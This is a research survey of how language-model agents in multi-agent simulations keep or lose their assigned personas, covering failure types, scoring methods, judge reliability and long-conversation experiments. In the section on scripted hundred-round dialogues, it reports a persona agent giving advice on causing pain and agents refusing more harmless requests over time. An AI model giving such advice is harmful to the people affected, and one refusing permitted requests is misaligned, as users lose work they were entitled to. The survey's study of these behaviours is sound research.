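# Role consistency in multi-agent simulations run by language models, and the effect of long shared context

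## How a language model plays several people at once, and how it can fail

A multi-agent simulation is a computer experiment in which a language model writes the lines of several imaginary people who talk to one another. The researcher gives each participant, or agent, a persona consisting of a name, a history, traits, opinions and goals. The agents then bargain, argue, pass on news or make friends, and the researcher studies the results. The method grew out of agent-based modelling, in which programmers had to write every rule for how a simulated person decided, moved or imitated a neighbour. With a language model, a paragraph of ordinary prose can replace those rules.

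Multi-agent simulations depend on role consistency, meaning that each agent keeps to its persona, to what it has said before and to what the other agents have established. Agents often fail at this, and some of the failures are easy to confuse with one another.

### What an agent consists of

In most of these studies, one model plays every part. It writes one message at a time and keeps nothing between messages. OpenAI's developer documentation describes each request to a model as "independent and stateless", and according to Anthropic's *Using the Messages API*, programmers send the full history of the conversation with every request. Both companies also offer to store the conversation and resend it for the programmer, though OpenAI still bills the stored text as input each time. Anthropic also lets programmers invent earlier replies and present them to the model as its own.

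Between turns, an agent is a persona and a record on a disk. In *Stop Acting Like Language Model Agents Are Normal Agents*, Perrier and Bennett (2025) argue that adding memory does not change this, because any persistence the agent seems to have depends on how somebody selects, shortens and reinserts the old text.

*Reproducible Social Structure Emerges From Free-Form Interaction Among LLM Agents* (Alisch, Murthy and colleagues, 2026) describes a simulated world of fifty agents, each with a fixed persona and a memory that it wrote for itself. The researchers swapped either the personas or the memories between pairs of agents, then gave the agents a set of personality tests. Across twenty pairs, both kinds of swap moved the recipient's results about 60% of the way towards the donor's, and swapping memories moved them slightly farther than swapping personas. The researchers also restarted a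 running world after two agents had exchanged memories and conversation history. From its next turn on, each agent behaved like the one whose history it now had, although its persona was unchanged. All twenty pairs involved the same authoritarian character and the same model, so the 60% figure may not hold for other characters or models.

### One round, step by step

The program that runs the simulation first decides whose turn it is. The simplest rule is a fixed rotation, which Junprung (2023) used for an early murder mystery with six agents in *Exploring the Intersection of Large Language Models and Agent-Based Modeling*. In *Persona Inconstancy in Multi-Agent LLM Collaboration* (Baltaji, Hemmatian and Varshney, 2024), a chat manager chose the speakers in groups of five. *Can Agents Read the Room?* (2026) lets the previous speaker suggest who goes next, with a rule to stop any one role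 from dominating. In *Agent Sociodrama* (2026), every agent first rates from 0 to 10 how urgently it wants to speak, and may choose to stay silent.

These rules also determine which messages each agent has read when it speaks. When ten agents speak in rotation, the last has read nine new messages that the first had not. Roytburg and Ippolito (2026), in *Disentangling Models from Personas in Heterogeneous LLM Simulations*, avoid this in their simulated social network by having a random 30% of the agents act at the same time and hiding the new posts from everyone until the next step.

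Next the program assembles the context, which is all the text the model will read before it writes. The context begins with the system prompt, the instructions that come before any conversation. In *Echoing* (Shekkizhar, Cosentino and colleagues, 2025), the system prompt template for agents who buy and sell contains the agent's identity and objectives, the date, and an account of what the agent values, marked as not to be revealed. The shared transcript, the record of what everyone has said, follows the system prompt. Some simulations send a digest instead of the transcript. An agent in Roytburg and Ippolito's network reads a recap of its recent activity, a one-line reminder of its persona and a ranked feed of posts, while *Agent Sociodrama* keeps a limited number of memories about each relationship and drops the full transcript.

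The program must also mark who said what, which is awkward because a chat model expects a system prompt followed by messages from a "user" and an "assistant". With two agents, the program can treat each as the other's user. When Junprung's seller of Pokémon cards is about to speak, the program labels the seller's past lines "assistant" and the buyer's "user", then swaps the labels for the buyer's turn. With three or more agents there are not enough labels, so the program puts several people's lines into one user message and writes their names into the text, as Junprung did with "Bob said:". Yang, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-User Large Language Model Agents*, describe the same merging of speakers in assistants that serve several people at once, and warn that more people and longer contexts mean more mistakes about who said what.

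Finally, the model writes a message, and the program adds the speaker's name and puts the message at the end of the transcript, which completes one turn. The transcript usually excludes any private reasoning. In Shekkizhar and colleagues' set-up, for example, agents exchange only the messages. The next call sends the same transcript, with the new message added, under a different persona. A round ends when every agent has had a turn.

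### The arithmetic of a shared transcript

Language models process text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Suppose ten agents each have a 200-token persona and write 100 tokens per turn. One round adds 1,000 tokens to the transcript, and twenty rounds add 20,000. With N agents, L tokens per turn and a persona of P tokens, each agent's context holds P + NLR tokens after R rounds. As the meeting goes on, the persona's share of that context, P/(P + NLR), falls towards zero, while the share made up of the agent's own words, LR/(P + NLR), approaches 1/N.

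| Meeting | Context in tokens | Persona | Agent's own words | Other agents' words |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 agents, 1 round | 1,200 | 17% | 8% | 75% |
| 10 agents, 5 rounds | 5,200 | 4% | 10% | 87% |
| 10 agents, 20 rounds | 20,200 | 1% | 10% | 89% |
| 2 agents, 100 rounds | 20,200 | 1% | 50% | 50% |

The bottom two rows show why an experimenter should consider whose words fill a context as well as how long it is. The two contexts are the same length, and the persona takes up an equally small share of each. But the agent in the ten-agent meeting reads mostly other agents' words, while half of what the other agent reads is its own. If the ten-agent meeting goes worse, length cannot explain the difference.

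Twenty rounds of ten agents take 200 calls. Because of the resending, the model reads about two million tokens over those calls to write 20,000. The model's context window, the most text it can handle in one request, also limits how long the meeting can run. Junprung had a window of 4,096 tokens, which this meeting would exceed during its fourth round. The model in Alisch and colleagues' world had 65,536, enough for about 65 rounds.

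A model may give a short instruction at the top of the context far more weight than its length suggests, so researchers can't infer the persona's influence from its share of the context. They need experiments and measurements inside the model to find out how much weight it keeps.

### A town meeting with three agents

An invented example helps distinguish the failures. A researcher sets up a meeting of three agents to discuss whether their town should close Mill Street to cars. Ruth owns the bakery on Mill Street, speaks bluntly, and opposes the closure because vans bring flour to her front door. Omar is a retired bus driver who wants the street closed. Lena, the town treasurer, has no opinion yet, and her persona includes the fact that the town has £40,000 for the project.

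Ruth starts out curt and hostile. By the fifteenth round she is thanking everybody for their contributions and setting out the merits of both sides in balanced paragraphs. She is no longer much like the woman in her system prompt, though she has said nothing false. This is persona drift, in which a character diverges further from its persona as the conversation goes on.

A contradiction is narrower, because it needs two statements that cannot both be true. If Ruth says in round two that the flour comes at five in the morning and in round nine that it comes at noon, she has contradicted herself, even though her persona gives no hour. *PICon* (Kim, Im and colleagues, 2026), which presents a method of questioning agents until they contradict themselves, gives the example of a simulated patient who denies any drug allergy and later reports a severe reaction to penicillin. The paper counts only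 factual conflicts, so a change of tone does not qualify. Neither do mixed traits, such as being outgoing yet liking to stay at home, because real people have them too.

Omar can also contradict another agent. Lena has told the meeting that the town has £40,000, and four rounds later Omar proposes new paving "out of the £90,000 we already have". He treats the different sum as common knowledge, so the three agents no longer share the same facts about the town. If he had challenged her figure, this would be an ordinary dispute. Checking Omar only against his persona and his own earlier words would not reveal the contradiction.

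Suppose that Ruth, after a long exchange with Lena, begins to speak for the treasury. She asks the others to keep their proposals within budget and promises to report back to the council. This is echoing, in which an agent takes on its partner's role, perspective or goals in place of its own. In one of Shekkizhar and colleagues' hotel bookings, the customer agent started to talk like the hotel and offered a package, which the hotel's agent accepted. Baltaji and colleagues describe a similar failure called impersonation, in which an agent with one nationality speaks as a person of another because the discussion mentioned that nationality.

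An agent that conforms keeps its role but gives up its assigned opinion for the group's. Once Lena agrees with Omar, Ruth, still blunt and still a baker, says she supports the closure too. Nobody has answered her point about the vans, and the only thing that has changed is that she is outnumbered. Baltaji and colleagues use a stricter test, in which they question each agent privately before and after the discussion. They count an agent as conforming when it agreed with its teammates in public but disagreed with them both times in private. A question put to an agent outside the conversation is called a probe. The program can put it to a copy of the agent, so that neither the question nor the answer enters the meeting.

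The last failure occurs across the group. All three agents end up recommending a six-month trial followed by a review, in nearly the same words. The group has lost its heterogeneity, the degree to which its members differ from one another. Persona collapse is when agents with different personas come to behave alike. It can happen even if no single line of the transcript is wrong, and it may appear in the first round, before any agent has had time to drift.

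In a meeting that goes well, by contrast, Lena reports that the street would close only at ten in the morning, after the deliveries. Ruth replies that the deliveries were her only objection and that she will vote for the closure. Lena has answered the objection that came from Ruth's persona, and Ruth changes her mind as the woman in the system prompt plausibly would. Her first and last votes are the same as in the case of conformity, so a study that compares only the votes would count a success as a failure, or the reverse. To tell the two cases apart, one has to read the argument, or rerun the meeting without Lena's report and see whether Ruth still switches.

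Any of these failures may not be visible in a single message. *Classic AI Scaffolding for LLM Social Agents* (2026) distinguishes producing a fluent next utterance, which models usually manage, from behaving coherently over a whole social episode.

### How an artefact becomes a finding

If the researcher runs the meeting a hundred times and ninety runs end in agreement, the reason may be that the model writes three versions of one moderate person, not that open discussion brings divided towns together. Wu, Peng and colleagues (2026), in *LLM-Based Social Simulations Require a Boundary*, call this tendency the "average persona". They note that when all agents follow the same rule of imitation, consensus follows from the rule, so observing it teaches the researcher nothing new. Of the 21 published simulations they reviewed, 14 compared their agents with human data or earlier findings about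 people. Nine of those 14 checked whether the agents varied as much as people do, and most of the nine found less variety.

Seemingly harmless choices about how to write a prompt can also change a simulation's results. In *Stop Drawing Scientific Claims from LLM Social Simulations Without Robustness Audits*, Ye, Cao and colleagues (2026) had agents play ten rounds of the Prisoner's Dilemma, a game in which each player gains by betraying the other, but both do better if they both cooperate than if they both betray. They wrote the same persona as plain prose, as a list and as a table. Changing only the format shifted one model's cooperation rate by as much as 76 percentage points but another's by only one point, so a researcher cannot know in advance which results are fragile.

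*The PIMMUR Principles* (2025), an audit of 576 simulation studies, includes reruns of five published experiments. One had reported that false news spreads among agents with a human-like confirmation bias, but its prompt had told the agents to show that bias. Without that instruction, the share of agents who believed the story fell from 56% to 33%. In another, agents' friendships had seemed to follow a well-known theory of social balance. When the agents had to infer from conversation who was friends with whom, instead of reading it in the prompt, the share of balanced outcomes fell from 61% to 34%. A third experiment, on how social networks grow, still produced its main pattern, a few agents with very many friends, under a more realistic design. The five are not a random sample, since the auditors chose studies that already broke one of their rules.

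### Four suspected causes

A model may stop playing Ruth consistently for several reasons. One is length, since twenty thousand tokens of any text, even unrelated text, might weaken the effect of a 200-token persona. Another is order, both where the persona appears in the context and who speaks before whom. *Bias Cascade* (2026) points to earlier work suggesting that scheduling and exposure to information may shape the outcome more than the agents' communication does. What the other agents say could also sway Ruth, as easily in a short meeting as in a long one.

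The fourth is the model's default behaviour, the way it responds when it has no persona. Roytburg and Ippolito give an idea of how strongly a model can influence the way its personas behave. They used several models to run the agents in one social network and rotated which model played which persona. With two models, the model explained 10% of the variation in how many comments an agent's posts drew, and the persona explained 9%. With four models, the figures were 32% and 6%. Comment counts measure attention rather than consistency, but readers in that network evidently responded more to the model than to the persona.

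Researchers cannot separate these causes in an ordinary simulation, because they grow at the same time. By round twenty, Ruth's context is long, her persona is far back in it, and most of what she has read came from Omar and Lena. The same model also wrote their lines, so even when Ruth copies them, she may be moving towards the model's defaults.

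## How consistency is scored, and how far the scores can be trusted

Researchers need to measure how far an agent has strayed from its role before they can work out why. A large study produces more dialogue than people can read, so researchers usually use a model judge, which is a language model that scores other models' messages. The failures a judge can find depend on what it reads and what it has to decide.

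### Three scores for one dialogue

Abdulhai, Cheng and colleagues (2025), in *Consistently Simulating Human Personas with Multi-Turn Reinforcement Learning*, define three measures in terms of a judge's verdict, J(x, y). The verdict is 1 if statement y is consistent with reference x, and 0 if it is not. Take an agent with persona P that has written T lines, r₁ to r_T. Prompt-to-line consistency is the share of those lines that fit the persona:

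Prompt-to-line = 1/T × Σ J(P, rₜ), summed over t = 1 to T

The judge in their study, Meta's open model Llama-3.1-70B, read the persona and a single line, without the conversation around it.

Line-to-line consistency ignores the persona and compares each line with all of the agent's earlier ones:

Line-to-line = 1/(T − 1) × Σ min[J(r₁, rₜ), …, J(rₜ₋₁, rₜ)], summed over t = 2 to T

Because the formula takes the minimum, a line scores 1 only if it conflicts with none of the earlier lines, and one conflict lowers the score as much as ten do. The sum starts at the second line, since the first has no earlier lines to conflict with. To save computing time, the judge reads the conversation so far and lists any earlier lines that clearly conflict with the new one, instead of judging each pair separately. The program then deletes the other speaker's lines from that list.

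Question-and-answer consistency tests how the agent replies to direct questions. The judge writes K multiple-choice questions from the persona (five in this study), each with a correct answer aₖ. At turn t the agent gives its own answers, âₜₖ, and the score is the share it gets right over all turns and questions:

Question-and-answer = 1/(TK) × Σ Σ J(aₖ, âₜₖ), summed over t = 1 to T and k = 1 to K

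The agent receives its persona again, along with the conversation so far, just before it answers.

Ruth, the baker who opposes closing Mill Street because vans bring flour to her front door, shows how far the scores can diverge. Suppose she says five things:

| Ruth's line | Fits the persona | Fits all her earlier lines |
|---|---|---|
| 1. "I own the bakery on Mill Street." | 1 | – |
| 2. "My flour comes by cargo bike, never by van." | 0 | 1 |
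| 3. "So I'd be glad to see the cars go." | 0 | 1 |
| 4. "I'm voting for the closure." | 0 | 1 |
| 5. "I start baking at four in the morning." | 1 | 1 |

Her prompt-to-line score is 2/5, or 0.4, and her line-to-line score is 4/4, or 1. She is perfectly coherent, but as a different baker.

Suppose her fifth line is "The van leaves my flour at the front door." That fits her persona, so her prompt-to-line score stays at 0.4. But it conflicts with line 2, so her line-to-line score drops to 3/4, or 0.75, even though she has returned to her persona. Her question-and-answer score might stay high throughout, because an agent that has just reread its persona can correctly answer that the flour comes by van, whatever it said in the meeting.

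### What ordinary models scored

Abdulhai and colleagues applied the three measures to small open models in three settings: two strangers getting to know each other, a student with a preferred way of learning, and a patient talking to a therapist. The dialogues ran to 10, 20, 40 or 60 turns and totaled about 39,000 lines. The agents had some help staying in role, because the prompts reminded them to do so and the program regenerated a line if the agent forgot its role.

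| Setting | Model | Prompt-to-line | Line-to-line | Question-and-answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Open conversation | Llama-8B | 0.619 | 0.992 | 0.752 |
| | Gemma-2B | 0.871 | 0.900 | 0.780 |
| | Mistral-7B | 0.955 | 0.984 | 0.793 |
| Student | Llama-8B | 0.824 | 0.800 | 0.867 |
| | Gemma-2B | 0.511 | 0.928 | 0.870 |
| | Mistral-7B | 0.728 | 0.975 | 0.892 |
| Patient | Llama-8B | 0.657 | 0.681 | 0.779 |
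| | Gemma-2B | 0.665 | 0.984 | 0.854 |
| | Mistral-7B | 0.863 | 0.964 | 0.810 |

In open conversation, Llama-8B's agents contradicted their own earlier lines less than 1% of the time on average, but about 38% of their lines conflicted with their personas. One published dialogue shows how an agent can stay coherent while departing almost entirely from its persona. The persona describes Ethan, who was born in Wisconsin and works for a brewery there, reducing its carbon footprint. Asked where he comes from, Ethan replies that he grew up in the Pacific Northwest and works in search and rescue. He then tells a story about a stranded hiker and discusses his non-profit's work with local communities.

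Ethan's prompt-to-line score of 0.6 is generous. The judge marked his first two lines as inconsistent but passed the other three, in which he talks about the non-profit. Read on its own, each could come from any keen environmentalist. Ethan also didn't drift, because he was out of role from his first line. A score averaged over a dialogue doesn't show whether an agent started badly or got worse.

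Longer dialogues lowered some consistency scores and raised others. Between 10 and 60 turns, Llama-8B's prompt-to-line score fell from 0.738 to 0.571 for patients, barely changed for students (0.848 to 0.829), and rose from 0.488 to 0.714 in open conversation. Abdulhai and colleagues also found that line-to-line scores rose with length for Llama-8B and Mistral-7B. They explain that out-of-role lines tend to agree with one another, so they consider this measure less reliable on its own.

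A smaller test of 30 conversations covered two larger models, Llama-70B and Qwen3-32B. Both scored at least 0.94 on prompt-to-line consistency as students and in open conversation, but only 0.639 and 0.459 as patients. Llama-70B was also the judge, so it scored its own output in part of this test.

### Asking the agent and watching it

Instead of checking answers against the persona, Luo and Laban (2026), in *SPASM*, compare them with what the agent said at the start. They ask about its concerns, emotions and motivations before the conversation begins, and repeat the questions as it goes on. An embedding model turns each answer into a vector, a list of numbers chosen so that texts with similar meanings point in similar directions. If E(A₀) is the vector for the first answer and E(Aₜ) the vector for the answer at turn t, then

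Drift = 1 − cos(E(A₀), E(Aₜ))

Vectors that point the same way have a cosine of 1, so the drift is 0. At right angles the cosine is 0 and the drift is 1.

This method needs no judge and can detect gradual change. However, an agent that misread its persona at the start and never wavered would show no drift. Embeddings also depend on wording, not just meaning. "I oppose the closure" and "I support the closure" differ by one word, so a complete change of mind might produce a lower drift score than a harmless rephrasing.

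Personality questionnaires are also probes, and researchers often treat the answers as a guide to how an agent will behave. *The Personality Illusion* (2025) compares models' self-reported traits with their behaviour in tasks based on real situations. Only about 24% of the links between a trait and a task were statistically significant. Of those, 52% ran in the direction expected in people, compared with 50% by chance.

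An outside observer can instead rate how the agent behaves when nobody is asking about its persona. Gonnermann-Müller, Haase and colleagues (2026), in *Stable Personas*, used both methods on the same conversations. They gave agents personas with high, moderate or low levels of attention deficit hyperactivity disorder (ADHD) symptoms, and had each agent talk to a neutral partner who asked only simple questions. At turns 6, 12 and 18, the agent filled in a standard clinical questionnaire about itself. Three model judges, which had not seen the persona, filled in the observer version. Both scales run from 0 to 36.

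Across seven models, agents with the high-symptom persona rated themselves at 28.2 on turn 6 and 28.4 on turn 18, while the observers' average rating fell from 17.5 to 14.0. For the moderate persona, the self-rating was 16.8 both times, while the observers' rating fell from 13.2 to 10.8. A researcher who used only the self-ratings would have concluded that the personas were stable.

The observers' ratings might have fallen for reasons other than a fading persona. The conversation could have moved to subjects where the symptoms would not come up. The observers also read the whole conversation so far at each check, and may rate a long text differently from a short one.

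In a second experiment by the same group, reported in *LLM-Based Educational Simulation* (Gonnermann-Müller, Haase and colleagues, 2026), agents played students over nine exchanges, or eighteen messages, and the judges rated only the latest three exchanges each time. In free conversation, the observers' rating of the high-symptom persona still fell by 4.0 points, so the decline is not explained by the judges having more text to rate as the conversation went on. When a script replaced the partner and kept bringing up lectures, group work and homework, the rating fell by only 0.1. The agents could evidently still show the symptoms late in a conversation if the subject called for them. But the script may have prompted symptoms that the agents would otherwise have stopped showing, and the experiment can't separate the two explanations.

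The second experiment also gives a reason to distrust the self-ratings. Agents told only "You are a student" rated themselves at 18.2, and agents with the moderate ADHD persona rated themselves at 18.0. The observers gave the student-only agents 4.4. A middling questionnaire score can therefore come from the model's default behaviour.

The observed decline can be much steeper in longer conversations. In *Prompting Against Persona Drift*, Leins, Haase and colleagues (2026) ran conversations of 28 messages about a school day and had four judges rate every block of four messages on a scale from 0 to 54. When the agents got no reminders of their personas, the average fell from 27.5 in the first block to 7.6 in the last. The agents talked freely, so here too a change of subject may account for part of the fall.

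Opinions show a gap similar to the one found for ADHD symptoms. In *Are LLM Agents Behaviorally Coherent?*, Mooney, Woldense and colleagues (2025) first asked agents to rate from 1 to 5 how strongly they agreed with statements such as "Taxes help to meet the needs of society", and asked how easily others could sway them. They then paired the agents to discuss the topic, and a judge scored each pair's final agreement from 1 to 5.

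Pairs with similar views agreed more, but pairs with opposite views still averaged about 3.6 for agreement, and fewer than 1% of all conversations scored below 3. Stated openness to persuasion did not help predict the outcome when two agents held opposite views, where it should have mattered most. Only 6 of 28 combinations of openness led to more agreement in those conversations than pairing the two most stubborn kinds of agent. Two agents that both disliked something also agreed less than two that both liked it.

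Mooney and colleagues put the expected score for opposed pairs at 1.8, half the score they observed. This figure assumes that opposed agents should disagree as strongly as like-minded agents agree, which may not be true even of people, who are often polite when they disagree. The scores also depend on the judge, a small model with seven or eight billion parameters. The researchers gave it a sample conversation for each score, but a judge that tends to avoid low scores would still produce much the same pattern. The finding that agents seldom disagree openly is therefore more reliable than the estimate of how much disagreement is missing.

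### How well judges agree with people

The simplest check on a judge is how often it gives the same verdict as a person. This can mislead when most lines are fine. Two raters who each pass 90% of lines at random will agree on 82% of them (0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1). Researchers therefore also report kappa, which removes the agreement expected by chance:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

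A kappa of 0 means agreement is no better than chance, and 1 means it is perfect. If the two raters agreed on 85% of lines, their kappa would be only 0.17. In *ES-MemEval* (2026), a test of chatbots that offer emotional support, the judge's ratings of one system's dialogues exactly matched the human ratings 86.7% of the time, but kappa was 0.19, mainly because people had given nearly everything high marks.

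Abdulhai and colleagues asked about thirty people to rate lines from 1 to 6, and counted 4 or more as consistent. Their tables and their text report different averages:

| Source of the figures | Judge with people | People with one another |
|---|---|---|
| Tables | 80.03%, κ = 0.552 | 72.91%, κ = 0.303 |
| Text | 76.73%, κ = 0.400 | 69.16%, κ = 0.063 |

In both versions, the judge agreed with people more often than people agreed with each other, but the versions report different levels of agreement among people. A kappa of 0.303 is modest, while 0.063 is close to chance. If people can hardly agree on what counts as consistent, their ratings are a weak standard for evaluating the judge.

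Some of the judge's published verdicts are also hard to defend. One simulated patient, Alex, has severe imposter syndrome and attributes every success to luck. Alex tells the therapist, "I'm constantly feeling like I'm on borrowed time", and fears that one wrong move will bring everything down. Most readers would call that a good portrayal. The judge marked it as out of character, on the grounds that Alex should be doubting himself rather than fearing failure, and gave the dialogue a score of 0.4. The larger models scored worst as patients, and errors by the judge may explain part of that shortfall. Such errors matter more because Abdulhai and colleagues later trained models with the prompt-to-line score as the reward.

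Judges do better with a narrower question. To check the ADHD ratings in *Stable Personas*, five psychologists rated 20 written accounts of a working day. Their average rating and the model judges' average had an intraclass correlation of 0.95, where 1 is perfect agreement. But the agents had written each account in one go, and the psychologists did not check the conversations, where the judges agreed with one another least. That agreement fell from 0.83 at turn 6 to 0.69 at turn 18. Leins and colleagues report 0.973 for the average of their four judges, but this is also agreement among models, and Gonnermann-Müller and colleagues warn that such agreement could come from a shared bias.

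In general role-play, how closely model judges agree with people varies. In *From Facts to Insights* (2026), scores from GPT-5.1 correlated with those of two human annotators at 0.82 and 0.84, close to the 0.88 between the annotators. *Persistent Personas?* (2025) compares its judge with only one person, one of its own authors. On a five-point scale for dialogue quality, the two gave the same score 64% of the time and came within a point of each other 94% of the time. Kappa ranged from 0.12 to 0.96 depending on the task, and was lowest where several answers were equally acceptable. In *CPO* (2025), judges chose between two role-play dialogues. The best judge matched the five human annotators 73.9% of the time when they all agreed, and did worse when they were divided.

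A judge with a moderate error rate can still be useful for comparing averages over thousands of lines, as long as its errors are random. If it scores patients more harshly than students, its errors will look like a difference between personas, and if it is less accurate on long transcripts, they will look like drift. Researchers can check for this by having people rate a sample of lines from every setting, both early and late in the conversations.

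A more basic skill is recognizing which character is speaking. *PersonaEval* (Zhou, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) gave models a short exchange from a novel, script or video and asked which of four or five described characters had spoken the second part. The best model was right 68.8% of the time, compared with 90.8% for people. The test included only cases in which another model, Qwen-max, assigned the right answer at most 50% confidence, so it was harder for models than ordinary dialogue would be. The models tested date from mid-2025, and those that reasoned before answering did best, so newer judges may well have narrowed the gap.

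### Failures that the scores do not catch

Even a perfect judge would miss some of the failures in the Mill Street meeting, because most of these measures score one agent at a time. The table shows which methods could be expected to catch each failure.

| Failure | Prompt-to-line | Line-to-line | Direct questions | Observers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ruth becomes polite and balanced | Perhaps | No | Unlikely | Yes, if they rate bluntness |
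| Ruth changes the hour her flour arrives | No | Yes | No | Unlikely |
| Omar turns Lena's £40,000 into £90,000 | No | No | No | Unlikely |
| Ruth speaks for the treasury | Yes | Perhaps | Perhaps | Perhaps |
| Ruth gives in to the majority | Yes | Yes | Perhaps | Perhaps |
| All three recommend the same trial | No | No | No | No |

Methods that look for contradictions can easily miss a change of tone. *How Persona Conditioning Changes Open-Ended Task Execution* (Ji, Lee and colleagues, 2026) assesses style separately. Its judge reads the whole dialogue and uses a checklist to assess whether the voice, tone and vocabulary of the earlier turns persist.

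The line-to-line measure misses Omar's mistake because it discards conflicts between speakers. Echoing is easier to detect, though Shekkizhar and colleagues built a separate judge for it.

The first two measures record a conflict when Ruth gives in to the majority. Abdulhai and colleagues acknowledge that their approach may also penalise a justified change of mind. Real people change their views and contradict themselves, so a perfect score is not necessarily the most realistic.

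Loss of variety across a group is the hardest problem to detect from scores like these, because a bland line contradicts no persona. In another of the published dialogues, an agent playing a West Virginian called Deborah thanks her partner for "sharing your passion for nature", and the judge marks the line as consistent with her background, though almost anyone could have said it. Abdulhai and colleagues noticed that Llama-8B's conversations were much more varied than Mistral-7B's, and suggest this is why Llama-8B scored lower. A simulation in which every agent talked like Deborah could therefore score higher than one whose agents were distinct but sometimes contradicted their personas.

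## Experiments that lengthen the conversation without a second simulated person

In most of the dialogues described so far, a second agent wrote about half of the text, so its influence could have caused the drift as easily as the length of the conversation could. An experimenter can remove that influence by writing the other side of the conversation in advance, so that the agent receives the same messages whatever it says.

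### A hundred rounds with a scripted user

*Persistent Personas?* is the most thorough experiment of this kind. The researchers used the system prompt to give a model the persona of one of eight fictional characters, such as the vampire Lestat, Michael Scott or the computer HAL 9000, and to tell it to stay in character. They then sent it more than 100 scripted messages, one per round. That is more rounds than 99.99% of the conversations in WildChat, a large collection of real chatbot logs.

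The researchers used two kinds of script. The persona-directed script was an interview, for which GPT-4o wrote questions such as "What is your favorite book or author?" The goal-oriented script consisted of real users' requests to chatbots, such as a request for a shortbread recipe or a four-day plan for Lyon. Each script ran twice, with the messages shuffled, so that the results would not depend on one order. Including the runs without a persona, this produced 36 long dialogues for each of seven models.

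The researchers cut each finished dialogue at ten evenly spaced points, from no history to the full dialogue, and asked every test question after each of the ten histories. In a dialogue of 102 rounds, the cuts fall after rounds 0, 11, 22, 34 and so on up to 102. They reused the dialogues because generating a new long one for every test question would have required far too many resources.

The questions covered personality, the character's own life, ordinary instructions, and requests that a model should or should not refuse. A model judge also rated the replies in the dialogues from 1 to 5 on knowledge of the character's background, on style, and on staying in character.

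All three ratings fell as the dialogues went on, especially in the goal-oriented ones. This comparison is not quite fair, because a request for a shortbread recipe gives Lestat fewer chances to sound like himself than a question about his childhood does. The personality interview is a better test, since the agents answered the same questions after both kinds of dialogue. Their traits moved away from the character's and towards those the model showed without a persona, especially after goal-oriented dialogues. Answers about the character's life also got worse, but by similar amounts after both kinds of dialogue.

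To check whether the agents were returning to default behaviour, the researchers used a program that finds word patterns distinguishing two sets of texts. At the start, one model playing the character Gaston typically used "Gaston" and "fights" together, while the same model without a persona typically used "As", "an" and "AI" together. After the full dialogues, the program found 41% fewer patterns that distinguished the two.

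Refusals mostly changed in the same direction. With no history, an agent playing Lestat gave advice on causing pain, but after 102 rounds of interview it refused in the usual language of an AI assistant. Refusals of harmless requests fit this pattern less well. Agents started out refusing more of these requests than the model did without a persona, and they refused even more as the interviews went on.

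Each model's longest dialogue ran from 60,000 to 110,000 tokens, and the context windows ranged from 131,000 to a million, so the decline did not happen because the persona had dropped out of the context. Larger models lost less of the persona, but even the largest lost a statistically significant amount.

A scripted user removes the partner's influence, but the agent's own earlier replies can still affect it. By round 100, its context contains a hundred of them, and if the early ones were bland, the agent may just be continuing in that style. *Persistent Personas?* also has no neutral dialogue of equal length for comparison, so it cannot fully separate the effects of length and content. The gap between interviews and requests does suggest that content matters, because it remained after the researchers accounted for differences in token counts.

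### Replacing the conversation with filler

In *CONTEXTECHO*, Ding, Yu and colleagues (2026) made the missing comparison, but for the assistant's own persona, or default behaviour, in coding sessions. In a new chat, a model asked for its favourite programming language tends to reply that it has no preferences. After hours of debugging, the same model may answer "Python" and give its reasons. The model in this study therefore drifts away from its default behaviour, whereas the fictional characters drifted towards it.

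The researchers collected 57 long sessions from 29 volunteers, mostly of software work. At chosen points in a session, they asked unrelated questions in copies of it. They also asked the same questions after filler made of meaningless pseudo-Latin, with the same number of characters and the same turn structure. A judge scored each answer from 0 (drifted) to 3 (fully assistant-like). The drift gap is the score after filler minus the score after the real session. Any effect of length alone should lower both scores and cancel out.

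The main results come from five questions about the model as a programmer. On one session of 1,242 user turns, Claude Haiku 4.5 averaged 2.23 after filler and 1.40 after the real text, a gap of 0.83. Of the 23 models tested on this session, 17 had a gap of at least 0.30. Others had almost no gap, including Claude Opus 4.1 at −0.05. Sums and questions about capital cities produced no gap in 21 of the 22 models that answered them, so the session had not made the models worse at answering questions in general.

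The gap appeared early in the session, whereas drift that built up with length would have made it grow throughout. Claude Sonnet 4.5 had a gap of 0.68 after a single step of the agent's work. For Claude Sonnet 4.6, the gap was 0.04 after five steps and 0.68 after 25. Across all 57 sessions, Claude Sonnet 5 showed a gap at the first checkpoint that shrank slightly afterwards. Most of these tests used a context of about 30,000 characters, so a later checkpoint did not necessarily mean a longer text, but the gap did not grow when the researchers used the full sessions either. Shuffled sessions and sessions from unrelated projects shifted the answers about as much as the true history. The models were evidently reacting to the kind of text they had read rather than its length.

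Coding programs deal with a full context window by compaction, in which a model summarises the session so far and continues from the summary. If old text causes drift, compaction might undo it. Over 169 compactions, the gap changed by an average of −0.03, with a 95% confidence interval from −0.074 to +0.019. Ding and colleagues conclude that compaction neither reliably resets drift nor makes it worse. However, the average gap in these sessions was only about 0.17, so the result rules out a reliable full reset but is consistent with compaction removing over a third of the gap.

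The size of the gap also depends on the judge. For Claude Sonnet 5, five judges from different model families gave averages between −0.12 and +0.17, so they disagreed on whether it had drifted. They agreed that Claude Haiku 4.5 and GPT-5.5 drifted more than Claude Sonnet 5 and Claude Opus 4.8. Some of the apparent drift may also be imitation of Claude, because all 23 models in the main comparison read a session that Claude had written, with the replies presented as their own.

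According to the study, a model's default behaviour can change with the text in its context. A simulated agent that loses its persona during a technical discussion may therefore not end up sounding like the model in a new chat.

### Interactive stories that contradict themselves

Both of those studies measure manner and character more than contradiction. *Can LLM Agents Stick to the Script?* (Ma, Yan and colleagues, 2026) tests whether a model can avoid contradicting established facts. The model narrates an interactive story based on one of 100 film synopses, and a second language model, acting as the player, says what the main character does. The player is instructed to cause trouble, for example by making accusations without evidence or skipping ahead in the plot, so the experiment tests length and pressure together.

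Stories start with an average of 17 facts and 12 commitments. A commitment is a rule about the plot, such as that Tony Stark must be captured before he builds his armour. In every round, which is a player's action and the narrator's reply (the paper calls this a turn), the narrator receives the current facts and all the commitments again. A judge then checks that the reply is consistent with them and responds to what the player did. The run ends at the first conflict that a second check confirms, or after 100 rounds. In a story based on *Alien*, the facts placed Dallas on the bridge, but the narrator put him in a doorway and said he was not on the bridge, without explaining how he had moved.

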